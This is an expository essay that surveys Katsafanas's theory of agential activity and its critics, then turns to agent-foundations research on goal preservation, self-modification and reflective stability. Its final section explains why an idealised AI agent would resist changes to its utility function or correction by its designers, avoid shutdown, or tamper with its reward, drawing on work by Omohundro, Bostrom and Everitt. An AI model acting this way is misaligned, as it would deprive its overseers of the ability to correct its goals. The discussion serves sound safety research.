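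Requiring that her approval also survive learning where her values came from would help only if the brainwashers had left some of her old values alone. In a simpler version of the story, from Cyr's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth is a student whose professor has neuroscientists increase her interest in her work. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, weighs the reasons on both sides, and stays behind. If she learned what the professor had done, she might well be furious, because the neuroscientists probably didn't touch her dislike of other people running her life. Beth the philosopher may have no such dislike left, and she might even thank the dean. The added requirement would then miss her case, even though her manipulation was more thorough.

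Mele's own solution doesn't depend on what the manipulated person would think. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, opposes it to Frankfurt's view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind his desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way." Mele's favourite counterexample is an exceptionally nice person who has worked hard to become so. Overnight, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. He proposes that a person is not morally responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

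- for years before the manipulation, her values kept her from acquiring even a desire to do that kind of thing;
- she was morally responsible for having those values;
- very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, transformed her values suddenly and radically, so that the action attracted her;
- as a result, either she could not bring herself to do anything else, or the only values that would have helped her to do so were also implanted, and were radically unlike her old ones.

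This rules out one sort of history without requiring her to have any history at all. Mele avoids that requirement because of Athena, a character who "magically comes into existence" as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and who can shed any of them. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but if she is, he thinks she might be responsible for the first thing she does.

Whether a manipulator caused the change matters less than one would expect. In an earlier article, Mele asks readers to imagine that a brain tumour caused the change in Beth, and he expects most of those who excused her before to excuse her still. He cites a real patient whose paedophilia was caused by a tumour and disappeared after surgeons removed it. The sudden arrival of a new attitude does not always matter either. Mele also describes Phil, a kind man who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise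 or blame. Surgeons change this belief overnight but leave his kindness as it was. The next day Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does on Saturdays, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit for it. Mele doubts that many readers could be persuaded to deny him that credit.

Katsafanas could borrow Mele's condition and replace "responsible" with "active". The nice woman would then be passive when she kills. But the condition is narrow. It probably doesn't cover Beth, who must have wanted to review a manuscript now and then even before the dean intervened. It doesn't cover Wolf's JoJo, since his father shaped him from childhood and he had no earlier values to lose. It doesn't cover the contented anorectic either, because her values changed over months and she may always have wanted to be a little thinner. Katsafanas would be adding a clause to handle a case that nobody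 has met, while the more realistic cases would still pass his test.

A broader condition has trouble with ordinary cases. Cyr argues that if anyone is ever responsible for anything, children must at some point become responsible for actions that come from a character they had no hand in making. Cyr sees no relevant difference between these children and Beth, who has also just acquired a character from elsewhere. Adults change in similar ways. Marcela Herdova has argued that people can't rationally choose a major change in their values for the reasons that might justify it. If that is right, a condition strict enough to exclude Beth may also exclude religious converts and new parents.

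Cyr proposes that history affects how responsible people are but never removes their responsibility entirely. A wicked man who does something good after a conversion deserves some credit for it, but less than someone who formed a good character by his own efforts. Likewise, Beth is responsible for her review, but less so than Ann is for hers. Cyr's explanation is that luck reduces control, and Beth's new character is entirely a matter of luck, whereas Ann has had some influence on her own. As Beth reflects on her new values and revises or endorses them, the luck matters less and she becomes more responsible, as a child does.

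This might appeal to Katsafanas, who also thinks activity comes in degrees. But his degrees measure how close an agent is to equilibrium, and Ann and Beth are equally close. He would need a second scale for how much the agent had done to form the values by which she approves. One could defend this, because "the agent's own contribution to producing an action" might well include what Ann did over the years to become someone who works late. But then a person could be high on one scale and low on the other, and it is hard to see how to combine them into a single answer. Beth also would not care about her position on the second scale, so she could hardly be aiming at it.

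On balance, Katsafanas does better to accept that Beth is active, which is less strange than it sounds. Whoever wrote the manuscript should thank Beth for the careful comments, because she read it and thought about it. Her old friends should blame the dean for the fact that she never comes to dinner any more, because he destroyed what she cared about, along with the values that would have led her to object. This would be a terrible thing to do to her even if everything she did afterwards was fully her own.

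The woman with the killer's values is a harder case for this answer, since Katsafanas has to say that the murder is her own doing. He could still deny that she is to blame for it, because Mele's condition is about moral responsibility, and a person's history might excuse her for an action that expresses what she now values. But Katsafanas would then have to give up explaining blame by agential activity alone.

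## Agential activity as an aim of every reflective action

Katsafanas argues that whenever a person considers what to do and takes her answer to settle the matter, she aims to be active in what she does. Success, the principle that an aim gives you a reason to do what achieves it, then gives her a reason to be active. She cannot lose this reason as long as she acts reflectively. This is his answer to someone who accepts his account of who is active but asks why she should care whether she is.

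In the Cambridge chapter Katsafanas gets through the argument in a few lines, and Robertson summarises the longer version in the 2013 book. The following steps are a reconstruction based on both:

1. When I deliberate, I take my answer to settle what I do.
2. So I aim to determine my action myself.
3. My motives influence my deliberation, often without my noticing, so determining my action cannot mean escaping their influence. It consists in being in equilibrium.
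4. So in every reflective action I aim at equilibrium.
5. Having this aim is part of what makes the action reflective.

### From deliberating to equilibrium

Hardly anyone will dispute that people who deliberate take their answers to settle what they do, since this is nearly what Katsafanas means by reflective action. This definition has an odd result for Bob, who decided not to drink and then drank. He knew what he was doing, but his drinking didn't come from his answer, so it isn't a reflective action in this sense and the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument depends on cases like that of Tom, the manager whose dislike of an employee affected his decision about a promotion. Tom acted on his answer but, if Katsafanas is right, still failed to achieve something he was aiming at.

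A person can take something for granted without aiming at it. As Claire walks to her desk, she assumes the floor will hold her, but its holding her is not one of her aims. Her decision to study is different. If she catches herself reaching for her phone an hour later, she puts it down and goes back to her book. People behave this way towards things they aim at, so it seems fair to say that Claire aims to do what she decided.

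Katsafanas needs more than this, because Tom also did exactly what he decided, and if that was all he aimed at, he succeeded completely. Tom must also have aimed for the decision to be his own and not the result of his dislike. That is believable of Tom, who went through the records and asked himself whether he was being fair, but less believable of a man choosing between two soups. The man takes his answer to settle what he will have, but he does nothing to keep his mood from influencing it and would think it silly to try.

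Katsafanas's wording in the Cambridge chapter gives him a better way to include the man with the soup. The man judges one soup preferable, which on Katsafanas's view involves aspiring to approve of his choice, and aspiring to approve involves seeking an approval that would survive more information about his motives. The step from approval to stable approval is somewhat plausible. Tom couldn't sincerely say, "I'm promoting her because she is the better candidate, though I'd see that she isn't if I knew what makes her look better to me." To judge that she is better, he has to suppose that the truth about his motives wouldn't change his mind.

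Tom's judgement commits him to thinking that his approval is stable, but it doesn't follow that he aims at stability. Similarly, anyone who believes that it is raining has to suppose that a better look out of the window would not reveal a dry street, but she need not have any aim to do with windows. Silk complains that Katsafanas moves back and forth between aims and commitments, and that one of his main inferences looks much better when he puts it in terms of commitments. This matters because Success is about aims. If Tom's approval isn't stable, he has made a mistake, but he has not necessarily failed at something he was trying to do.

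The best evidence for this aim may be how people react to the chance to learn their motives. Suppose a man of fifty buys a sports car. His sister offers to tell him why he really bought it, and he asks her not to. Katsafanas could say that the aim explains his reaction, because a man who didn't care whether his approval would survive knowing his motives would have no reason to stop her. But he seems at least as likely to be aiming to keep his approval, whether or not it would survive that knowledge.

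People can aim at a hypothetical condition without ever having heard of counterfactuals. A four-year-old who hides behind a curtain aims to be where her brother would not see her if he looked into the room. But she has her brother in mind, whereas most people choosing a soup don't have their motives in mind at all. It may therefore still seem strange that they aim to do something they would still approve of if they knew their motives.

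Katsafanas can reply that agents need only aim to determine what they do, and that doing so consists in equilibrium whether or not they know it. Similarly, a thirsty man who knows no chemistry aims at water, which is H2O. An example from Silk weakens this reply. Suppose someone aims to help the neediest person in the world and deplores showing mercy to one's enemies, and suppose the neediest person is his arch-enemy, Bert. It sounds wrong to say that he aims to help Bert. Silk uses the case against Katsafanas's argument about will to power, but it applies here too. Even if determining my action consists in equilibrium, I may aim to determine it without aiming at equilibrium.

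The damage is limited, because people seem to have reason to do what their aims require even when they don't aim at doing it. Silk can achieve his aim only by helping Bert, so if aims give reasons, he has a reason to help Bert, however little he likes it. Katsafanas could therefore drop the claim that people aim at equilibrium under that description, and say only that they achieve what they aim at when they are in equilibrium. But the argument would then depend on his analysis of activity. If Leffler is right that a detached observer of his own mind can be in equilibrium without determining what he does, the analysis fails and so does the argument. Equilibrium also has to be necessary for activity, as the "iff" in the handbook chapter makes it, and not just sufficient. Otherwise people could aim at activity and achieve it without equilibrium, just as someone who aims to get to Paris may be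 planning to fly rather than take the train.

A further question is how much stability people aim at. Katsafanas objects to Velleman that someone can aim at self-understanding and be satisfied with a little of it. Claire might likewise want an approval that would survive whatever she is likely to find out by next week, and not care about facts that only an omniscient observer could tell her. Silk is surprised that Katsafanas says so little about whether his objections to Velleman and Korsgaard apply to his own theory. Katsafanas can answer that Claire's judgement commits her to more than she cares about, since she can't think both that she is right to study and that the whole truth about her motives would show her to be wrong. That seems correct, but it again supports a claim about her commitments, and her aim may be more modest.

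Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, raises a difficulty for the claim that the aim is part of what makes an action reflective. A feature can be present in every action, as using energy is, without being part of what makes it an action. He offers a simpler account, on which an action is behaviour guided by a goal that the creature on some level represents to itself. A similar account of reflective action might require only that the person considered what to do and acted on her answer. The aim of equilibrium could then be present in every reflective action without being part of what makes it reflective.

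Katsafanas could accept this, because he needs only that the aim be present in every reflective action. But he would have to explain why it always is. Huddleston notes that animals with kidneys also have hearts, and there is a good biological explanation for that, but we can imagine a creature with kidneys and no heart. If we can likewise imagine a person who reflects but doesn't care whether her approval is stable, she would lack this reason to be active.

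### Acting and shmacting

Katsafanas doesn't always attribute this aim to the same range of actions. In the handbook chapter he claims it only for reflective action. According to Robertson's summary of the 2013 book, nothing counts as an action unless the agent aims to determine and control it. The narrower claim is easier to believe. When Amy makes a sandwich without thinking about it, she acts intentionally, but she doesn't take any answer to settle a question, so the argument from deliberation doesn't imply that she aims at equilibrium.

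The narrower claim makes it harder to answer a well-known objection to constitutivism, which David Enoch raised in 2006. Katsafanas explains it with chess. If he tells two people who are moving their rooks diagonally that this isn't chess, they could say that they are playing "shmess", which is just like chess except that rooks may move diagonally. The rules of chess then give them no reason to stop. Enoch thinks a person can respond to constitutivists in the same way. If Korsgaard tells her that action aims at self-constitution, she can say that she is "perfectly happy performing shmactions", which are very like actions but lack that aim, and she still has no reason to care about acting rather than shmacting.

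Katsafanas replies that by "action" he means any intentional activity, so an intentional activity that is not an action is a contradiction. In his 2013 book, as Robertson quotes it, he adds that deciding or trying to shmact would itself be an action, so it would already have the aim that the person hoped to avoid. In a passage that *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) quotes, Korsgaard similarly says that if you resolutely stand still so as not to act, you have chosen to stand still.

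This reply works only if the aim belongs to all intentional activity. Katsafanas grants that if a constitutive feature belongs only to a more refined form of agency, a person can escape it by engaging in a less refined one. Reflective action is more refined than intentional action, and Amy engages in the less refined kind whenever she makes a sandwich without thinking. So by his own standard, people can escape the aim of activity, and they do so many times a day.

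Katsafanas can still say that nobody escapes this aim on purpose. Someone who asks herself whether to go on reflecting, and decides against it, has reflected and acted on her answer, so her decision aimed at equilibrium. Robertson doubts that this reply helps Katsafanas much. It is contentious whether a decision is itself an action. Even if it is, what the person then does may not share its aim, since she might stably approve of deciding to do something without stably approving of doing it. People can also drift into living unreflectively without deciding to, like the members of what Nietzsche called the herd.

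The point about drifting is the hardest of these for Katsafanas to answer. He can say that anyone who asks why she should care about being active is already deliberating, so the aim applies to her. But it doesn't apply to someone who never asks. It would be odd if he acquired a reason to be active by wondering whether he had one, and lost it when he went back to drifting.

Constitutivists can reply to Enoch that nobody can opt out of agency. Even where this reply succeeds, it doesn't favour Katsafanas's aim over anybody else's, because the fact that people can't choose to stop acting doesn't settle what they aim at when they act. Velleman and Korsgaard can use the same reply, and *Agency as Normative Kind* argues that if it works for constitutivists, Aristotelians can use it to explain why moral judgements move people.

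Enoch has also objected that "you inescapably do this" no more implies "you should do this" than "you actually do this" does. Katsafanas agrees about things people merely do. If I stumble on a crack in the pavement, nothing counts as stumbling successfully. But if I stumble on purpose while acting in a play, I can succeed or fail, and Katsafanas thinks an aim always brings a standard of success with it. Robertson answers that meeting such a standard need not be good in any sense that gives people reasons. A serial killer can be good at killing without there being anything good about him or his killing. Katsafanas told Robertson that he regards this part of his theory as "a foundational move" rather than an assumption, because to realise the constitutive aim is to act successfully. Robertson thinks this is the very claim Katsafanas needs to justify.

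Huddleston suspects that Katsafanas is wrong to derive the standard of success from the aim. The rules of chess define winning, and players aim at checkmate because it is already the standard of success. Deliberation could be similar. Perhaps people do aim at an approval they could stand by, but they do so because such approval is worth having. Their reason to seek it would then not come from their aiming at it.

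Huddleston suggests that an inescapable aim might matter little. He imagines powerful economists who spray a potion into the atmosphere that makes everyone try to satisfy as many of their own preferences as possible in everything they do. Everyone would then have this aim, but he doubts that it would give anyone more than easily defeated reasons. The example is a weaker objection to the aim of activity than to will to power. Katsafanas bases will to power on the psychology of human motivation, which a potion could presumably change. He bases the aim of activity on what deliberating involves, so he can say that people who lost this aim would no longer be deliberating.

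### What the aim gives a person reason to do

If the argument works, everyone who deliberates has a reason to be in equilibrium. The jealous man who screams at his partner would be ashamed if he understood why. He can reach equilibrium either by not screaming or by persuading himself that a man in love ought to scream, as the clear-sighted jealous man believes. The aim gives him no reason to prefer one to the other because, as Katsafanas grants, it leaves open what his approval is based on.

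Aiming at agential activity gives an agent some guidance. Staying ignorant of his motives wouldn't help him reach equilibrium, which depends on whether he would still approve of his action if he knew them. So he has a reason to look into his motives, and a reason to hesitate when he suspects that he wouldn't like what he found. But a swindler who would still approve of swindling after learning his motives can follow this guidance fully and keep swindling.

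Katsafanas therefore joins the aim of activity to will to power, the aim of overcoming resistance. Will to power is supposed to give people a standard for judging the values that their approval rests on, and the aim of activity is supposed to explain why they can't just disown will to power.

People can plainly disown some of the aims they are stuck with. Religious ascetics may think that they will never be rid of their desires for sex and comfort, and fight them anyway. Katsafanas asks why someone couldn't take the same attitude to an aim present in every action. Velleman's answer is that whoever asks why we should aim at self-understanding is asking for self-understanding, and so already shares the aim. Katsafanas relies on the aim of activity instead, which nobody can achieve while knowing about her will to power would undermine her approval. Silk and Robertson both reconstruct the argument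 that he builds on this in the 2013 book. In outline:

1. Whoever acts is committed to approving of her action, and to an approval that survives the truth about its motives.
2. Will to power is among the motives of every action.
3. So she is committed to an approval that survives learning how will to power moves her.
4. So she is committed to approving of will to power.
5. So she should reject any value that conflicts with will to power.

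For Katsafanas, a value conflicts with will to power, roughly, when it implies a reason to do something that will to power gives a reason not to do. Nietzsche opposed compassion, charity, equality, altruism and the absence of suffering, among other things, and Katsafanas thinks at least some of these values conflict with will to power. So the aim of activity, which by itself gives no objection even to the swindler, is supposed to help show that many decent people have the wrong values.

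Many critics dispute that will to power is behind everything people do. Huddleston points out that he is very short-sighted and leaves his glasses in the same place every night so that he won't have to hunt for them in the morning. He also doubts that someone sipping iced tea on a porch in the spring sunshine is aiming at power in any sense. Even when people do meet resistance, he says, they may not be aiming at it, just as a pilot who has to fly through clouds is not aiming at the clouds. If that is right, the aim of activity has nothing to do with resistance in such cases, because equilibrium concerns only motives. The pilot merely puts up with the clouds, so they are not among his motives, and he can approve of his flight whatever he thinks of them.

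Even if will to power is a motive every time, step 4 doesn't follow, because a person can disapprove of that motive and still approve of the action, as Sally does with her smugness. The aim of activity does count against some values, but mainly those that demand purity of motive, like Ruth's. Someone who values compassion because suffering is bad can cheerfully admit that she also enjoys a challenge.

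Silk has another objection to the same step. Katsafanas writes that "the only way we can act is to endorse will to power". But to act, people need only aim at stable approval, and they can fail to achieve it, as a chess player can lose. Someone who deplores will to power may be in disequilibrium whenever she acts. If Katsafanas is right about her aim, she has failed to achieve it, but she hasn't endorsed will to power.

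Approving of will to power also would not obviously require her to give up the values that conflict with it. A teacher may be glad that vanity makes him prepare his lessons carefully and still value modesty. Sometimes vanity and modesty will give him reasons to do different things, and he will have to choose between them. People often live with such conflicts without concluding that they must give up one of the values.

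### Robertson's three readings of "committed"

Much depends on what it means for an agent to be *committed* to approving of will to power. Robertson tries three readings, using an imaginary woman, Christine, who values compassion, charity and equality and sees no conflict among them.

The word might simply describe agents. On this reading, anyone who acts values power and would reject values that conflict with it if she fully exercised her agency. Christine doesn't reject them, so she must not be fully exercising hers. Robertson replies that this doesn't explain why she should change. If the answer is that changing would make her a more unified agent, she can ask why she should want to be one.

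Alternatively, "committed" might mean that Christine should reject her values because what they recommend doesn't count as action, and there are reasons only for actions. Robertson says she can then take up Enoch's objection. What she does looks just like acting, except that her approval would not survive more knowledge of her motives. She can call it shmacting and ask why the difference matters. Katsafanas has a good reason not to hold this view, since he thinks an action needs only to aim at equilibrium, so Christine acts even when her approval is unstable.

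On the remaining reading, Christine does act, but she should reject the conflicting values because she is committed to realising more power than they allow. Katsafanas confirmed to Robertson that this is what he means. So he has to show that people are committed to seeking a great deal of power, not just the small amount that comes with any action. On his account, even watching a sitcom involves overcoming some resistance, since one has to pay attention and hold oneself up on the couch.

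The aim of activity plays a part in Katsafanas's answer. He argues that if I approve of fulfilling an aim in everything I do, I can't also ask why I should strive to fulfil it. Because power comes in degrees, he thinks this commits me to fulfilling it as far as I can. Silk points out that a person can reasonably endorse making money without endorsing making as much as possible. Robertson is willing to grant that people have some reason to seek as much power as they can. But Katsafanas says that other reasons can outweigh those that come from power, so this doesn't show that Christine has more reason to seek power than to be compassionate.

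Katsafanas has a second argument, which does not depend on approval. Reasons that come from power are present in every choice, while other reasons are present only in some, so over a lifetime the reasons from power will usually prevail because there are more of them. Someone choosing between a life of loafing and one of philosophy will sometimes have a good reason to rest, but she will always have a reason from power to get back to work. Robertson objects that this implausibly treats all reasons as equally weighty, since a reason to help somebody in desperate need surely counts for more than a reason to help somebody in mild difficulty.

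### Aims that the agent endorses

The aim of activity may affect which reasons people have in another way. According to Leffler, Katsafanas says in the 2013 book that he needs Success only for aims the agent endorses. That version is easier to accept than the one in the handbook chapter. Bob aims at his drink but doesn't endorse the aim, so on the book's version he need not have any reason to drink.

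The restriction also applies to the aim of activity itself. A painter who prizes spontaneity might accept that whenever she stops to choose, she seeks approval that would survive scrutiny, and find this depressing. If she doesn't endorse the aim, the restricted principle gives her no reason to fulfil it. Katsafanas could treat her as he treats the person who deplores will to power. The aim of activity is presumably among the motives of all her reflective actions, so she can't be in equilibrium if knowing about it undermines her approval of them. But this gives her a reason to change her attitude only if she already has a reason to seek equilibrium, and she doubts that she has one.

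Since the painter is unusual, most people would probably endorse the aim if somebody explained it to them. A person who endorses the aim and achieves it is more troubling. Robertson imagines Fred, a ruthless serial killer who cares about little besides killing. Fred stably approves of killing, and evading capture for years gives him plenty of resistance to overcome, so both of Katsafanas's aims seem to give him reasons to carry on. Huddleston, who has a similar example, argues that the theory needs stronger reasons on the other side and that it doesn't explain where their strength comes from. As Robertson reads him, Katsafanas suggests that we can condemn people like Fred because what they do conflicts with what we value. This may give us a reason to protect ourselves from Fred, but it doesn't show that Fred has more reason to stop than to continue.

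## Goal preservation and reflective stability in artificial agents

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically, including agents that can inspect and rewrite themselves. Katsafanas asks whether a person would still approve of her action if she knew her motives, while these researchers ask whether an agent that could change its goals or its way of deciding would keep them. Their agents are much simpler than Claire or Tom. Each has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and does whatever it expects to lead to the highest number. When these researchers write that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, they usually mean only that its utility function gives that thing a higher number.

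An agent could change itself by rewriting its code, persuading its maintainers to rewrite it, or damaging its own circuits. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, think it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from discovering a way to do this, so they look for agents that would not want to. They study perfectly rational agents because they regard perfect rationality as a limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent.

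### Why a paperclip maker would refuse to make staples

Suppose a machine runs a factory, and its utility function is the number of paperclips it will make from now on. If nothing changes, it expects to make 10 million. An engineer offers to replace its utility function with one that counts staples. Staples are easier to make, so the machine would then stop making paperclips and make 20 million staples.

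Suppose the machine rates both futures by its current utility function. It gives 10 million to carrying on and 0 to the change, so it declines. The staple function would give 0 to carrying on and 20 million to the change, but the machine doesn't use that function to decide. It declines because a machine that counted staples would make fewer paperclips. It doesn't need to dislike staples or be attached to its present self.

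The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave this argument in 2008, in a paper on what he called the basic drives of AI systems, meaning tendencies that a system will have unless something counteracts them. One of these is to get its own goals clear. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a machine that plays both chess and checkers. The machine has to decide how to weigh one game against the other, and it can record the answer in a utility function. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), another text on the site, argues that a chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would end up playing less chess.

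Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull that willpower might resist. Most people have reason to file their tax returns, he notes, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro's drives are also unrelated to the Nietzschean drives in Katsafanas's argument for will to power. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity".

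This applies only to final goals. The paperclip machine can drop the subgoal of buying steel if it learns that aluminium makes better paperclips. Bostrom also thinks that keeping its final goal can matter more to a software agent than surviving. The machine could let the engineer switch it off if an exact copy were about to take over the factory, since the copy would make just as many paperclips. But it would not let him change its goal, even if he left it running.

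Sometimes an agent's present goals give it a reason to change them. Omohundro mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system that agrees to "rehabilitation". Suppose the paperclip factory is bankrupt and will close tomorrow. A stationery company offers to keep it open if the machine starts to value staples as much as paperclips, and the machine expects it would then make 3 million paperclips along with the staples. Its present utility function assigns 3 million to accepting and 0 to refusing, so it accepts.

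Bostrom describes four more cases. To get others to make deals with it, an agent may come to value keeping its promises for their own sake and let others check that it does. It may change its goals to please or thwart others who care what those goals are. It may already have a final goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it may delete part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than the part is likely to be worth, as the paperclip machine might if it had a long table of values for paperclips made on Mars.

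People seem to protect their goals less carefully. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. The father who now prefers staying in with his daughter might have foreseen this change and had a child anyway. Bostrom suggests that such a person may have had a final goal of caring about somebody, or of living as a parent does. People may also have inconsistent goals, and change some of them to remove the conflict.

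Real AI systems may have many goals too, which makes their behaviour harder to predict than the paperclip machine's. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises a parallel argument, that nearly any agent will try to avoid shutdown because it can do more for its goals while running. It objects that what serves one of an agent's goals need not serve all of them taken together. Suppose a household robot wants clean floors but wants even more to do as its owner asks. It has a reason to keep running, but it may still let her switch it off.

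This criticism weakens the argument for goal preservation less if the utility function already weighs all the agent's goals against one another. The robot might give up its interest in floors if its owner asked, but only because doing so served what it valued overall. We could predict this only if we knew its goals and how much each one counted, though, and much of the appeal of Omohundro's argument was that it seemed to need no such knowledge.

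Goal preservation might also make an AI system reluctant to become more intelligent. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a system may prefer to stay as it is because an improved version might not share its goals. This depends on the order in which the system acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. A system with the first two abilities but not the third would have a reason to hold back. Salib argues that the safer orders are much more likely than the dangerous ones, which are presumably those where a system can improve itself before it recognises the risk. Similarly, *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a less advanced agent might not understand which changes to itself would preserve its preferences, and so might find no safe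 improvement even though it would want one.

### Three ways to value the future

The paperclip machine declined the staple function because it judged the future by its present utility function and foresaw how the change would affect its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent lacking either feature may ruin itself. At each step in their model, the agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function or the policy (a complete plan of what to do in any situation) that it will have at the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies this value by a factor γ for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a perfect score at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

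Suppose the paperclip machine's output is worth 0.6 a step, which adds up to 6. The machine finds that it could install a new utility function that gives 1 to everything. After that it would have no reason to make paperclips rather than anything else. Suppose it would make so few that each later step would be worth only 0.1 by its old function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it might rate its options, which they call "value functions":

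| Value function | Which utility function judges later steps | How the agent expects to behave later | Rating if it leaves itself alone | Rating if it installs the new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | As it would now | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | As it would now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | As it really would after the change | 6 | 1.5 |

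The hedonistic machine installs the new function because it expects to be perfectly satisfied, judged by the standards it will have then. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its own function in the same way. Its only remaining goal is then to keep anyone from changing it back. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its score, and people might find it hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues think the danger is greatest for agents that aim at whatever score they will have at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards.

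The ignorant machine expects to go on making paperclips whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to whether it installs the new function. It might therefore damage its own circuits or install a useless policy by accident.

Only the realistic machine is safe. It gets 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for each later one, which comes to 1.5 after discounting, so it leaves its utility function alone. To prove this in general, Everitt and colleagues start with an agent whose policy is the best possible by its original utility function. If a new policy would do worse in some situation that might arise at the next step, the agent rates it lower than its present policy and doesn't adopt it. Any policy it does adopt is therefore also the best possible in every situation it might meet next. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

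Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that an agent would not modify itself if it required a definite gain to do so. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their theorem also covers agents that choose at random between equally good options. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, as long as it does no worse by its original goal. Its new policy could also contain terrible plans, but only for situations that will never arise.

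The theorem rules out only changes that the agent would make to its own goal. A chess program that values having its board register a win would not change that value, but it might tamper with the board to make it register one. If its designers had given it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct the mistake. Designers might also want an agent's utility function to change as it learned what to value. A realistic agent would have a reason to modify itself to stop this learning, since it would judge the results by the values it started with.

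### Small errors that grow

Everitt's realistic agent never makes a mistake, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that makes only small ones. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the value it expects from its choices is never more than ε below the best available. Such an agent does almost as well as a perfect one if it cannot modify itself.

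If it can choose its successors, though, its small errors can add up. Discounting makes later losses look smaller from the start. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The agent can therefore begin a series of changes that will cost δ at step t, and still be within ε of the best choice at step 1, provided that

δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1).

This limit grows exponentially until it reaches the most the agent can lose. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the most it can lose is 10, and ε is 0.01. At the first step it can lose only 0.01, but by step 45 it can lose about 1, and by step 67 the full 10. The paperclip machine's first choice may therefore lose it only a hundredth of a unit by its own measure, and the factory might still make no paperclips at step 67.

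Other imperfections do not grow in this way. Suppose an agent always chooses the best option by its own standards, but its utility function differs from the one its designers intended by up to 0.01 a step. It can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which here is 0.2, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If its beliefs about the world are off by 0.01 instead, the limit is about 1.65. The loss is also bounded for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. None of these agents installs a successor that looks worse by its own slightly mistaken standards, so its mistakes stay the same size.

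Tětek and colleagues calculate how much an imperfect agent could deteriorate in the worst case, assuming that it can rewrite itself however it likes and that nobody corrects it. The worst case matters to someone who wants a guarantee, and Everitt's theorem gives one only for agents that make no errors in choosing. Telling the agent that it is fallible might not help much, since it would make the same kind of error when thinking about its fallibility.

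### Reflective stability and Newcomb's problem

Goal preservation concerns what an agent values, but an agent that can rewrite itself could also change how it reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition in *Reflective stability* covers both. He calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or modify its own code, it will build only successors that think similarly in that respect.

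Reflective stability is demanding because it requires an agent to approve of building only agents that share its goals. Suppose a machine accepts any plan that it expects to produce at least a million paperclips. It would approve of building another machine like itself, but it would also approve of building one that makes as many paperclips as possible, since either would be good enough. Yudkowsky calls the original machine reflectively consistent, because it can approve of successors like itself, but it isn't reflectively stable. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible is reflectively stable, because in ordinary circumstances it builds only machines that want the same.

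The best-known example of an unstable way of deciding comes from Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You have two boxes in front of you. One contains $1,000, and the other contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A very reliable predictor has already studied you and put the million in the second box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

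According to causal decision theory, you should do whatever will have the best effects. Nothing you do now can change what is in the second box, and taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second, so you should take both. Yet people who take both do much worse. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they get $11,000 on average (the certain $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million), while people who take only the second box get $990,000.

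Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory learns on Monday that a predictor will read its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. If the agent does nothing, the predictor will find that it takes both boxes, so the agent can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the second box, its new code will cause the predictor to expect this, and the agent can expect $990,000. It should therefore rewrite itself on Monday, by its own theory. By Tuesday night it would be too late, because rewriting itself could no longer affect what was in the box and would only cost it $1,000.

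The rewritten agent would sometimes take both boxes. Suppose another predictor had read the original code on Sunday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can affect that prediction, so the agent would design its successor to take both boxes from that predictor. The successor would treat two otherwise identical offers differently because one prediction came before Monday and the other after it. Writers sometimes call this successor "son of CDT" (causal decision theory).

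Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) hold in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that it is sometimes rational to make yourself irrational. If a billionaire offered you a million dollars to take a pill that made you believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you might do well to take it, but this would not show that anything was wrong with arithmetic.

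The billionaire pays people for having a particular belief, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasoning. Demski and colleagues call a problem fair if an agent's success depends on what it does and not on the details of how it thinks, so penalising a program for the programming language it is written in would be unfair. Newcomb's problem seems fair in this sense. The defender can still say that the predictor rewards people for what they were going to do, and that on Wednesday there is nothing to gain by taking one box.

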